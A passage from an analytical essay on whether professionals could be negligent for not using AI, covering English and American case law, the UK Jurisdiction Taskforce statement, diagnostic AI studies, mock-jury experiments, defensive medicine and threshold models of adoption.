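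Judges who follow *Bolitho* can resist drift by asking whether a practice makes sense, but the Lords expected them to reject expert opinion very rarely. Under *The T. J. Hooper* and *Helling*, judges can resist drift much more strongly, because common practice is never conclusive. But they can also misread the evidence and require a device that few professionals use. Hand guarded against this in *The T. J. Hooper* by considering what a radio cost and how reliable it was.

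Under the ALI's new standard, a jury may reject a common practice that has no evidence behind it. But the standard still depends on what other doctors regard as competent, and doctors may come to regard a tool's use as competent only because they use it every day.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group supported by the Ministry of Justice that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind any court, but Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges (*FutureProof*, 2026).

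The taskforce concluded that professionals can be negligent for not using AI. A court would decide whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used it in the circumstances. That would depend on any rules or guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent professionals do, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. The taskforce regards AI as a tool like any other, so it proposed no special test. The standard could therefore drift over time, as it can in the ordinary English law of negligence.

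Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the taskforce's three examples. A radiologist might be negligent if she does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available to her at a reasonable cost. An auditor might be negligent for not using AI to look for fraud among similar transactions too numerous for people to practically review one by one. A solicitor in the Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial disputes, might be negligent for not advising a client that it may wish to consider an AI-assisted tool to review large volumes of documents.

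The solicitor's duty is much lighter than the other two. She has to tell the client about an option, which the client can turn down, but she does not have to use AI to research the law or draft an argument. Lawyers have also long used software to sort documents, so she has more experience to draw on than with a new research assistant. The radiologist's case depends on a tool that is already known to be extremely effective. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that Bolam will remain central to such a case, so the radiologist could still defend herself by showing that responsible radiologists worked without the tool and had logical reasons to do so.

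The taskforce also wrote that professionals should ensure that an AI system has had enough testing to show that it suits the task. They could be negligent for using one without proper due diligence, especially if it is new or comes from an untested provider. The taskforce said a professional who does not oversee a system's outputs is "likely to be found negligent", which is stronger language than it used about not using AI at all.

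A professional who cannot find out how a tool performs therefore has a good reason not to use it, since using it without sufficient testing could itself be negligent. The solicitor in the taskforce's example would be safest if she told her client about the tool and what she did and did not know about its accuracy.

### Sir Geoffrey Vos's position

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the taskforce, is Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, so his speeches on AI attract attention even though they have no legal force. In *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, Vos (2024) told professional negligence lawyers that liability would arise as much from not using AI as from using it. His examples were a doctor who refuses to use an available tool to diagnose cancer and an auditor who does not use one to check for fraud.

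He based his argument on custom. He said professionals have to adopt "widely recognised practices and procedures", which in every field will eventually include AI. He did not say that the practices would have to be proven first. But he also said that lawyers could not yet trust AI's work without redoing it themselves, and that they should be cautious about any output that a person cannot evaluate. He wondered how a court could decide that using a 99% accurate tool is careful but using a 95% accurate one is not.

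In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) was more insistent that lawyers and judges must embrace AI. He called the usual argument about hallucinations entirely flawed, because a lawyer is responsible for false material in her documents, whatever its source. His first rule for using AI in legal work is that a human must check its output before anyone uses it. He also warned against holding AI to a higher standard than people. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, describes his own approach as "relatively conservative" and is concerned about hallucinations and users who do not understand the tools.

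Vos does not expect the checking to last. He said that a judge given a thousand machine-recommended decisions will inevitably approve them because of time and cost. He was talking about judges, but a solicitor with a thousand contract summaries would be under similar pressure. Vos did not explain how people would keep following his first rule under that pressure.

### A doctor who ignores a better diagnostician

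Suppose a doctor in a general hospital sees a patient with a puzzling illness. The hospital offers an AI diagnostic system, but the doctor does not use it. She makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers permanent harm.

The patient's lawyer would probably start with a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The company's AI system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) described an earlier study in which the AI reached 85% on such hard cases. The Stack's *Microsoft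 says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the physicians in that study could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, so the 2026 study is harder for a defendant to dismiss.

A court would first decide which physicians to compare the doctor with. The physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists, and a competent generalist with a very hard case would often ask a specialist. If the doctor did not, the patient has a simpler claim that doesn't involve AI.

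The court would then hear evidence about what her peers do. If responsible doctors in her position still diagnose without AI, she has a defence under Bolam, and probably in an American state that defines the standard by custom. Under Bolitho, her reasons also have to make sense. A dislike of computers would be a weak reason, and a lack of evidence that the system helps patients like hers would be a much stronger one.

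That answer is reasonable given the evidence from 2026. The journal's cases are difficult by design and come with a known diagnosis. In a simulation, every answer is accurate and immediate, whereas real patients forget things and test results come late. The study also compared AI with physicians, but a hospital needs to know whether physicians do better with the AI than without it, since they might ignore it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

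In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of real emergency department patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). But doctors had already treated these people, so the researchers could not see whether the model's advice would have improved the patients' care.

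A court that followed *The T. J. Hooper* could find that the doctor's whole specialty had been too slow to adopt the system, particularly if it was cheap and some hospitals already relied on it. *Helling* would help the patient less, because the eye-pressure test in that case involved no judgement. The AI was wrong on about one in six very hard cases, so the doctor would have had to decide whether to believe it.

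Even if the doctor was careless, the patient still has to prove that the AI would have prevented the harm. If she performs like the average physician in Microsoft's study, she gets 36 of 100 very hard cases right and 64 wrong. The AI gets 83 right. At most 36 of those are cases she also got right, so the AI must be right on at least 47 of the 64 she missed, or 73%. The same calculation for the more typical emergency cases gives at least 62%. If the simulation is a fair guide, the AI would probably have made the diagnosis that she missed.

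A correct AI diagnosis would have helped the patient only if the doctor had acted on it and the treatment had worked. If each of these had an 80% chance, the patient's chance of a better outcome in a very hard case could be as low as 47%, just under the balance of probabilities. Judges tend to decide each disputed fact separately rather than multiply the chances, which would favour the patient here. But the doctor might testify, as Dr Horn did, that she would have rejected the advice. The patient would then have to prove that rejecting it would also have been negligent.

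Claimants may also have difficulty reproducing what the AI would have advised if used properly, as Clyde & Co notes. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce suggested that experts could experiment with different prompts and scenarios. This would work best if the vendor had kept the version in use at the time, and the experts would still have to guess what the doctor would have typed. Hand did not have this problem, because every tug with a working radio would have heard the same forecast.

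Some courts might relax the rules on proving causation. The taskforce saw no reason in principle why English judges could not apply their existing exceptions for cases in which nobody can prove the cause in the usual way. The ALI's restatement has a section on lost chance, according to The ALI Adviser's *Torts*. That doctrine lets a patient recover damages for losing a chance of a better outcome, even if that outcome was never likely.

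The doctor would therefore probably win in 2026, mainly because her peers work as she does and nobody has shown that patients do better when doctors consult the system. A trial in ordinary hospitals showing such a benefit, or a professional guideline recommending the system, would weaken her defence far more than another simulation would.

### Claims so far

Eileen Garczynski, who advises the ABA's committee on lawyers' professional liability, conducts an annual survey of malpractice claims against lawyers. In May 2026 she reported a "huge uptick" in claims related to AI but said nobody was seeing claims against lawyers for not using it, according to New England Biz Law Update's *Experts foresee possible legal malpractice risk for those who eschew AI*. Christopher Hart, a Boston lawyer who specialises in AI and data protection, was not aware of any such claims either, but thought they would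 come once the profession had enough experience with AI to agree on a standard of care.

Brian Lamoureux, who sits on a Rhode Island Supreme Court committee on AI, gave two reasons why negligence claims against lawyers for not using AI might take a while to appear. Reports of lawyers in trouble for misusing AI have made others reluctant to adopt it, so a client can't easily show that competent lawyers use it. The client would also face an "uphill battle" to prove that a particular tool and prompt would have changed the result.

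The lack of claims for failing to use AI does not show that courts would reject one. Malpractice claims can take years to emerge, and clients and regulators are less likely to find out about a missed precedent than an invented citation. But the AI-related claims that insurers are receiving now come from lawyers who used AI.

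## Whether fear of liability changes what professionals do

Negligence law can hurry professionals into using AI only if they change how they work to avoid lawsuits. Doctors do, but usually only slightly. Economists have measured doctors' response by comparing states and hospitals with different malpractice rules, but there is far less evidence about lawyers and accountants. Most of the evidence on AI comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors. They tend to judge a doctor who followed an AI tool's advice more favorably than one who overrode it, but it is much harder to tell whether a doctor would be less likely to be held liable if she didn't use the tool.

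### States that changed the standard

Courts in some American states used to judge doctors by the customs of their own area and later switched to a national standard. Because states switched at different times, economists could see whether doctors in each state changed their practice afterwards.

Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, compared how often doctors in each state used various treatments and diagnostic procedures with the national rates. After a state adopted the national standard for medical liability, the gap shrank by 30% to 50%. For example, if doctors nationally performed a procedure on 30 of every 100 patients with some condition, the rate in a state that started at 20 would rise to between 23 and 25, and the rate in a state that started at 40 would fall to between 35 and 37. Frakes found no associated change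 in patients' health.

Frakes et al. (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found that county surgery rates also moved towards the national rate after the same legal change, more strongly in rural counties. Some of this movement may have come from changes in which doctors worked in a county, rather than from doctors changing how they practised. *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* sets out the theory that doctors are drawn to places where the law favours the kind of medicine they learned.

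This is good evidence that doctors respond to a change in what the law expects of them. Its implications for AI depend on how many doctors already use the technology. If most radiologists used an AI tool, the same pressure to follow the national norm would push the remaining regions to adopt it, whether or not it helped patients. While few use it, that pressure would discourage its use in a region that had adopted it early. Frakes also studied procedures that doctors already knew how to perform, and he measured the effect of a clear change in the law. No court or legislature has made a comparable change for AI.

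Other changes to malpractice law seem to have mattered less. In a working paper, Jena and colleagues (2015) studied reforms such as caps on damages, which change how much a doctor stands to lose but not the standard of care. They estimated that existing liability rules improve the quality of care only modestly, and suggested that this may be because the rules take their standards from the profession's own customs. A doctor who already does what her peers do has little reason to change when damages go up.

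### Defensive practice

Defensive medicine is treatment or testing that a doctor chooses mainly to reduce legal risk rather than to help the patient. It is common by doctors' own accounts. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, 84% of 211 surveyed doctors reported practising it, most often by ordering tests as a precaution. The practice was fairly mild, with an average score of 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 61% of them also rated their own understanding of the country's malpractice law as poor, so many were presumably reacting to what they imagined the law to be.

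Researchers can use the American military's rules on lawsuits to measure the effect of liability without relying on doctors' accounts. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their dependants can, and anyone can sue over care in a civilian one. When a base hospital closed, active-duty patients who moved to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these closures to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They called the evidence suggestive. Much of the difference appeared to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*.

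Fear of lawsuits can also make doctors do less. In a later study of births in the same military system, Frakes and Gruber found that doctors with immunity performed about 4% more caesareans, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* Gruber attributed this to doctors holding back when they worry that acting will harm a patient.

Whether fear of liability pushes a professional towards AI therefore depends on which mistake she expects to be held liable for. To a radiologist, software that looks for brain bleeds is like an extra test, and doctors usually protect themselves by ordering extra tests. The New York lawyer's position is closer to the obstetrician's, because an invented citation is easier to trace to her than a precedent she missed.

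Interviews suggest that many doctors also see AI as a legal risk. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) describes people in law and medicine as likely to hesitate over tools that could expose them to more liability. One clinician did not want to be told what to do unless somebody else took on the legal risk. A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "How do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Doctors in that study worried about cases in which their own judgement differed from the AI's, and *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) raises the possibility that courts could use an AI system as one more standard for judging doctors. *It's still 100% on me* (2026) adds that legal worries may make doctors worse at judging when to rely on AI. Doctors described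 these worries to researchers, but nobody observed whether they used AI less because of them.

Liability may also affect how good the tools are. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that designs a medical AI tool and a doctor who decides whether to consult it. The tool is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients, and the doctor is liable if she follows its wrong advice about one of them. As that liability rises from a low level, she consults the tool about fewer of these patients. Once liability is high enough, the company spends more on accuracy for them, and she consults the tool about more of them again.

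The model concerns an American anti-discrimination rule, leaves out malpractice and uses no data. It also assumes that the doctor knows how accurate the tool is for each group, which the New York lawyer can't find out about her assistant. Companies have less reason to pay for improvements in accuracy that their customers cannot see.

### When AI finds what the radiologist missed

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how potential jurors would react to a radiologist who had AI help. They recruited 1,334 adults to read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed (652 readers) or a cancer (682 readers). They randomly divided the readers of each case into five groups. One group read nothing about AI, and the others learned whether the AI had found the abnormality and, in some cases, how often it was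 wrong.

The participants had to decide whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share in each group who sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
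| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had found, the share of people who sided against the radiologist was nearly 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was not significantly different from the share with no AI. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

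Learning about the AI's errors helped the radiologist much more in the brain-bleed case than in the cancer case. When participants knew that half of the AI's alarms about brain bleeds were false, the share who sided against him fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not significantly different from the share in the group with no AI. In the cancer case, it fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%. The researchers suggested that participants may have thought the two illnesses and their outcomes differed in severity.

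They also suggested that hearing about a machine's mistakes makes people more forgiving of human ones. A simpler explanation is that the error rates were relevant to judging the radiologist. If half of a tool's alarms are false, a careful radiologist will often be right to dismiss one. If a tool that is wrong in only 1% of its all-clears also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see.

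A radiologist can use this defence only if somebody has measured the tool's error rate. If the vendor cannot supply that rate, jurors may assume that the tool is close to perfect. Fear of liability therefore gives professionals a reason to insist on testing before they adopt a tool, the opposite of what the argument about premature adoption predicts.

The same team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026. They gave 282 people one of two versions of the brain-bleed case, and in both the AI had correctly flagged the scan. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other he read it without the AI and then again with it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after a single reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after two. The 53% is close to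 the 56% in the earlier study when the radiologist used no AI.

Reading every scan twice would use up much of the time that AI might save, and it is unclear whether a second reading protects the radiologist when the AI misses something. Many radiologists will find it easier to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists are under pressure not to contradict it, because wrongly disagreeing will count against them. He pointed out that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, which would be a new form of defensive medicine.

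Radiologists do not report giving in to this pressure. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used a tool for detecting brain bleeds. Only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 found its false alarms rare enough to be acceptable. If the respondents act as they say, they will regularly overrule the tool and, when they are wrong, be in the position that Bernstein's participants judged most harshly. But a radiologist might distrust an alarm and still order another scan to be safe.

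### Following and overriding AI advice

Radiology software usually only marks a scan, but other systems recommend a treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked whether following such a recommendation increases a doctor's liability if the treatment goes wrong. Some legal scholars thought it would, at least for unusual treatments, because malpractice law favours standard care.

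In March 2020, the researchers gave about 2,000 American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI system that recommended chemotherapy doses. It recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after removing people who failed comprehension checks and a few others.

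Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whom the court appoints, instead of juries. The average ratings were:

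| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

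(The article prints the German doctors' highest rating as 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07 on a seven-point scale.)

In all four samples, participants gave the lowest rating to a doctor who chose an unusual dose against the AI's advice. They thought a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose was about as reasonable as one who accepted the advice, although lawyers would usually expect the standard dose to protect her from liability. In 2020 they rated her slightly lower than the doctor who accepted the advice. German doctors rated accepting unusual advice almost the same as accepting standard advice, so the AI's recommendation seems to have made an unusual dose as acceptable to them as the ordinary one.

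Tacconelli and colleagues stressed that the American pattern had held up since 2020, but the effect was smaller. A doctor lost 1.9 points by rejecting standard advice in 2020, compared with 0.7 points in 2023. The two American samples came from different survey panels, so this may not reflect a real change in public opinion, but it makes the legal advantage of following AI look smaller than the first study suggested. Most averages were also above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant leaned towards thinking the doctor's decision reasonable even when she had overridden the AI.

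The German doctors all worked at academic hospitals, and Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledged that these doctors may have less specialist and courtroom experience than court-appointed experts. Every sample judged the same story about chemotherapy, and people might react differently to a faster decision or a less serious illness.

### Is it safer to have the tool?

Tobia's and Tacconelli's teams compared doctors who followed AI advice with doctors who overrode it. Every doctor in their scenarios already had the AI. Tobia and colleagues wrote that their study therefore could not show whether a hospital would face less liability if it never introduced such a system. Of these mock-jury experiments, only Bernstein's 2025 study asked some participants to read about a radiologist without AI.

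Together, the results create a trade-off for hospitals. Once a hospital installs a tool, its doctors are usually safer from liability if they follow the tool's recommendations, but the tool also creates a record of every finding they dismiss. In Bernstein's brain-bleed case, a radiologist who missed the bleed was in a worse legal position if an AI had caught it than if there had been no AI.

Jurors see only the misses that lead to lawsuits, though, and a good tool should prevent some of those. Suppose the AI had flagged every bleed that a radiologist still missed, so that 72.9% of jurors would side with the patient each time, compared with 56.3% without AI. If each miss were equally likely to lead to a lawsuit, she would face less blame overall if the AI reduced her misses by more than about 23%. In the cancer case, the figure is 17%. A tool that reduces misses by less than this may increase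 her legal risk even if it helps some patients. Neither she nor the hospital can work out the effect on her risk without measuring how many more abnormalities she finds with the tool than without it.

Some of the blame for an AI's mistakes may also fall on its user. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* to divide fault in accidents involving generative AI, such as a data loss and a harmful weight-loss plan. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI. In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how one calculates the shift, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. None of the cases involved professional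 malpractice, where the professional is usually the obvious person to sue.

None of these experiments tested the situation that matters most for non-use liability, in which a radiologist turns down an AI tool that her hospital offers. Bernstein's comparison group read nothing about AI, so they did not know whether the radiologist could have used it. Jurors might think quite differently about a radiologist who they knew had turned down an available tool.

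A professional who declined to use an AI tool would probably fare worse with a jury as more of her colleagues took it up. Research has found that ordinary people judging negligence give more weight to what others do than to costs and benefits, and *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) replicated this with language models in place of human participants. Tobia and colleagues predicted that as AI became common, jurors would more strongly favour doctors who accept its advice. If the finding and the prediction are both right, jurors would reinforce standard-of-care drift.

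A lawyer in sole practice has more choice of software than a hospital radiologist, whose employer usually chooses it. If the New York lawyer uses her AI assistant and ignores a precedent it found, a client who later sues might obtain a record of the search and show it to a jury. If she never uses the assistant, there is no such record. The experiments give her little reason to start using it, but some reason to be careful about dismissing what it finds if she does.

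### Mock jurors and real verdicts

A person who reads a few paragraphs online and answers a question is not much like a juror, who hears experts from both sides, argues with other jurors and has to agree with them on a verdict. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy studies, has made this point, calling the experiment "just one piece of the complex picture of tort liability" in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*.

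A trial could increase or reduce the AI penalty. A competent defence lawyer would tell the jury about the tool's false alarms, and that information cancelled the penalty in the brain-bleed case. But jurors would also see the scan, and an abnormality looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that it is then hard to persuade jurors to excuse a trained person for missing it. Radiologists can usually reply that this is hindsight, but that reply is weaker when a machine pointed out the abnormality before the patient came to harm.

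The experiments are probably better at showing which facts make jurors harsher than at predicting how often doctors will lose. Even when no AI was involved, more than half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient after reading a short account of a serious injury. The comparison between groups is more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned to the versions they read.

Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, so few juries will ever consider these questions. Jurors' views still matter because both sides negotiate according to what they think a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the radiology studies, said that hospitals could use the findings when deciding whether to settle a case or buy an AI product. Tacconelli and colleagues also expected malpractice law to affect doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance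 and insurers. An administrator who reads that 73% of jurors blamed a radiologist for overriding AI may tell staff to follow the AI, whether or not a real jury would have agreed.

Real cases are only starting to appear. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 article by Sokol cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Lawsuits over earlier technologies also took years to appear, which suggests that more will follow. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after doctors began using it, compared with eight years for CT scans and four for MRI.

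## Pressure from clients, employers and rivals

Clients, employers and rivals also press professionals to use AI, and in 2026 some of their demands were more explicit than anything in the conduct rules. This pressure can produce the same adoption curve as a legal duty, so if most lawyers in a state adopted AI within two years, it would be unclear from the adoption rate alone whether they feared a negligence claim or the loss of a client. The difference matters because a state can reword a competence rule but has little say over what a bank demands of its law firms.

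### Why organisations copy one another

In a 1983 article reprinted as *The iron cage revisited* (2000), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways organisations in the same field become alike. The first is coercion, where an organisation changes because somebody it depends on, such as the state or a large customer, requires it to. The second is imitation, where managers who are unsure what works copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. The third is professional norms, which spread through shared training and associations until people in different organisations see the same practice as proper. DiMaggio and Powell thought the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of this similarity.

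Competence duties create more than one of these kinds of pressure. Rule 1.1 is coercive, because a court can suspend a lawyer who breaks it. Comment 8 works more like a professional norm, which bar associations spread through courses and guidance. When firms copy each other in adopting AI, the standard of care can also shift, and the threat of negligence claims can then coerce the firms that held out.

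A client's demand is also coercion in this sense, even though no law is involved. Imitation should be strongest where nobody can tell how well a tool works. The New York lawyer doesn't know her AI assistant's error rate, so a respected firm's use of it may be the best information she has, even if that firm was also copying others.

Hospitals seem to have bought surgical robots partly because their rivals had them. Barbash and colleagues (2014), in *Factors Associated With Adoption of Robotic Surgical Technology in US Hospitals*, studied hospitals that performed prostate removals between 2005 and 2009. A hospital was more likely to buy a robot if a larger share of the other hospitals in its area already had one. Large hospitals and teaching hospitals were also more likely to buy. Neighbouring hospitals may have had similar patients or heard from the same salespeople, so the pattern does not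 prove that they were copying each other. But they bought the robots without strong evidence. Yaxley and colleagues did not report their trial in *The Lancet* until 2016. It randomly assigned just over 300 men to robot-assisted or open surgery, and the two groups had similar urinary and sexual function 12 weeks later.

No rule of professional conduct required surgeons to use robots, but a surgeon whose hospital had bought one had reason to learn it, because the hospital needed enough robotic operations to justify the price.

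### A threshold model of adoption

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modeled groups in which each person decides whether to act based on how many others already have. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group that must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but he also listed the spread of innovations as an application.

Suppose a town has 100 lawyers. Twenty adopt an AI tool on their own judgement. Forty will adopt it once at least 20 lawyers use it, because they do not want to lose clients. The other forty will adopt it once at least half the lawyers use it, because not using it then looks negligent. The first 20 adopters are enough to bring in the second group, which raises the total to 60, and the remaining 40 then follow.

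Now suppose one of the first twenty lawyers is a little more cautious and waits for 20 colleagues to adopt the tool first. Only 19 lawyers adopt it, which is below everyone else's threshold, so adoption stays at 19.

Granovetter modeled the process as r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by round t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r. With 20 first movers, F(0) = 20%, F(20%) = 60% and F(60%) = 100%. With 19, F(0) = 19% and F(19%) = 19%, so the process stops at 19%.

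In this calculation, the tool spreads to all 100 lawyers if 20 are willing to start, whether it finds every precedent or misses half of them. Universal adoption would also be weak evidence of what the lawyers think of the tool, since 80 of them would have adopted it because others had. Granovetter warned against inferring individual attitudes from a group's behaviour for this reason.

The result does not depend on the round numbers. Granovetter also modelled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, around six people or fewer joined. Just above that figure, nearly everyone did. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in a group to its distribution. Two professions that are equally cautious on average could therefore end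 up at opposite extremes of AI adoption.

In the town of 100 lawyers, only the last 40 adopt AI because they fear being negligent. If the state bar convinced them that declining to use it was not negligent, adoption would stop at 60. But if those 40 would also have followed their clients once half the town used the tool, all 100 would still adopt it. Adoption goes from 20 to 60 to 100 whether or not client pressure would have been enough, so nobody can tell from the adoption curve alone how much the law contributed. The last 40 may also be wrong about the law, since in England the Bolam test could well protect them.

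The model takes lawyers' thresholds as given, but a tool's reliability could affect them, since lawyers would wait longer to adopt a tool that had embarrassed its first users. In its simple version nobody stops using the tool, so even a lawyer whom a judge has sanctioned over an invented case carries on. It also treats adoption as a yes-or-no choice, although a lawyer may trust AI to summarise emails but not use it for her briefs.

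The simple version also assumes that everyone watches everyone else and gives each person equal weight. Granovetter showed how friendships change the outcome. A lawyer with a threshold of 50% would not adopt when 48 of the 100 have. But if she knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom have adopted, and counts each friend twice, she perceives 63 adopters out of 120, or 52.5%, and adopts. A vendor can have a similar effect by adding AI to a subscription that lawyers already pay for, as the New York lawyer's research service did, because one curious subscriber who tries it may be the missing twentieth adopter.

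### Clients who want lower bills

Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have told their law firms that bills should fall because AI makes routine work faster, according to the Swedish report *Storbankerna kräver AI-rabatt av advokatbyråerna* (Colliander, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The Chinese report *摩根士丹利和花旗要求律所降费 分享AI带来的效益* (金融界, 2026), citing the same newspaper, adds that Goldman asked firms how much AI was saving them and wanted a share. Citi has started to make firms bid for work and state their savings from AI. Adam Meshel, who runs Citi's global legal affairs, expects the cost of each transaction to drop sharply if lawyers spend less time on it.

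Explicit AI discounts began to appear in tenders for legal work during 2026, according to Thomson Reuters figures in *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* (Colliander, 2026). *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes corporate clients who increasingly use AI and in-house lawyers instead of an outside firm.

A bank that asks its lawyers for a large discount can leave them too little time to check AI output, even if it doesn't intend that or care whether they use AI. Suppose a memo takes ten hours by hand. With AI, a lawyer drafts it in one hour and checks it in six, so she can offer the client 30% off. If the client insists on half price, the bill covers only five hours. Unless she works two hours unpaid, she has to cut the checking from six hours to four, and the client probably won't notice, because a partly checked memo looks much like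 a fully checked one.

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more work lawyers do with AI, the more they must check by hand, so the net value of AI to them is often negligible. If so, the savings that the banks want to share are much smaller than they think. Law firms would then have to either tell an important client this or check less.

The banks are among the world's largest buyers of legal services, so their demands are weak evidence of what a client with a parking dispute or a divorce wants. Individual clients are starting to use AI themselves. In a 2026 survey by Clio, a legal software company, nearly one in four American adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, writes that clients sometimes send him 20 pages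 of AI research when they have one question. If they want every argument checked, he can bill them for the extra time. A lawyer in his position has to check AI's work even if she doesn't use AI herself.

Rivals add to the pressure. Law360's *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow* describes law firm leaders as having to adopt AI or lose ground to competitors, while struggling to find responsible and affordable ways to use it. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports record spending by firms that mostly still bill by the hour. Such firms lose income when they work faster, so they have some reason to buy AI for show and use it sparingly, unless a client makes them charge fixed prices.

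In *What a difference a year makes* (Vos, 2025), Sir Geoffrey Vos told a legal technology conference that lawyers had generally been in denial about AI a year earlier and were now "piling into" it. He did not attribute the shift to a change in their duties. According to the Law Gazette, he told a conference for expert witnesses that clients expect lawyers to save chargeable hours with AI and that ignoring it was not really an option for anyone in litigation.

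### Courts and the cost of not using AI

When a winning party's lawyers work without AI, courts can reduce the legal costs that the loser must pay. An Ontario judge appeared to do this in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, in *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* The defendant had won a slip-and-fall case, and its lawyers claimed expenses that included $900 for legal research. Justice Whitten refused the $900 and wrote that with AI, counsel's "preparation time would have been significantly reduced". Law Times' *Judge says AI could have been used* reports that he cut the starting point for the lawyers' expenses by $11,404.08 in all.

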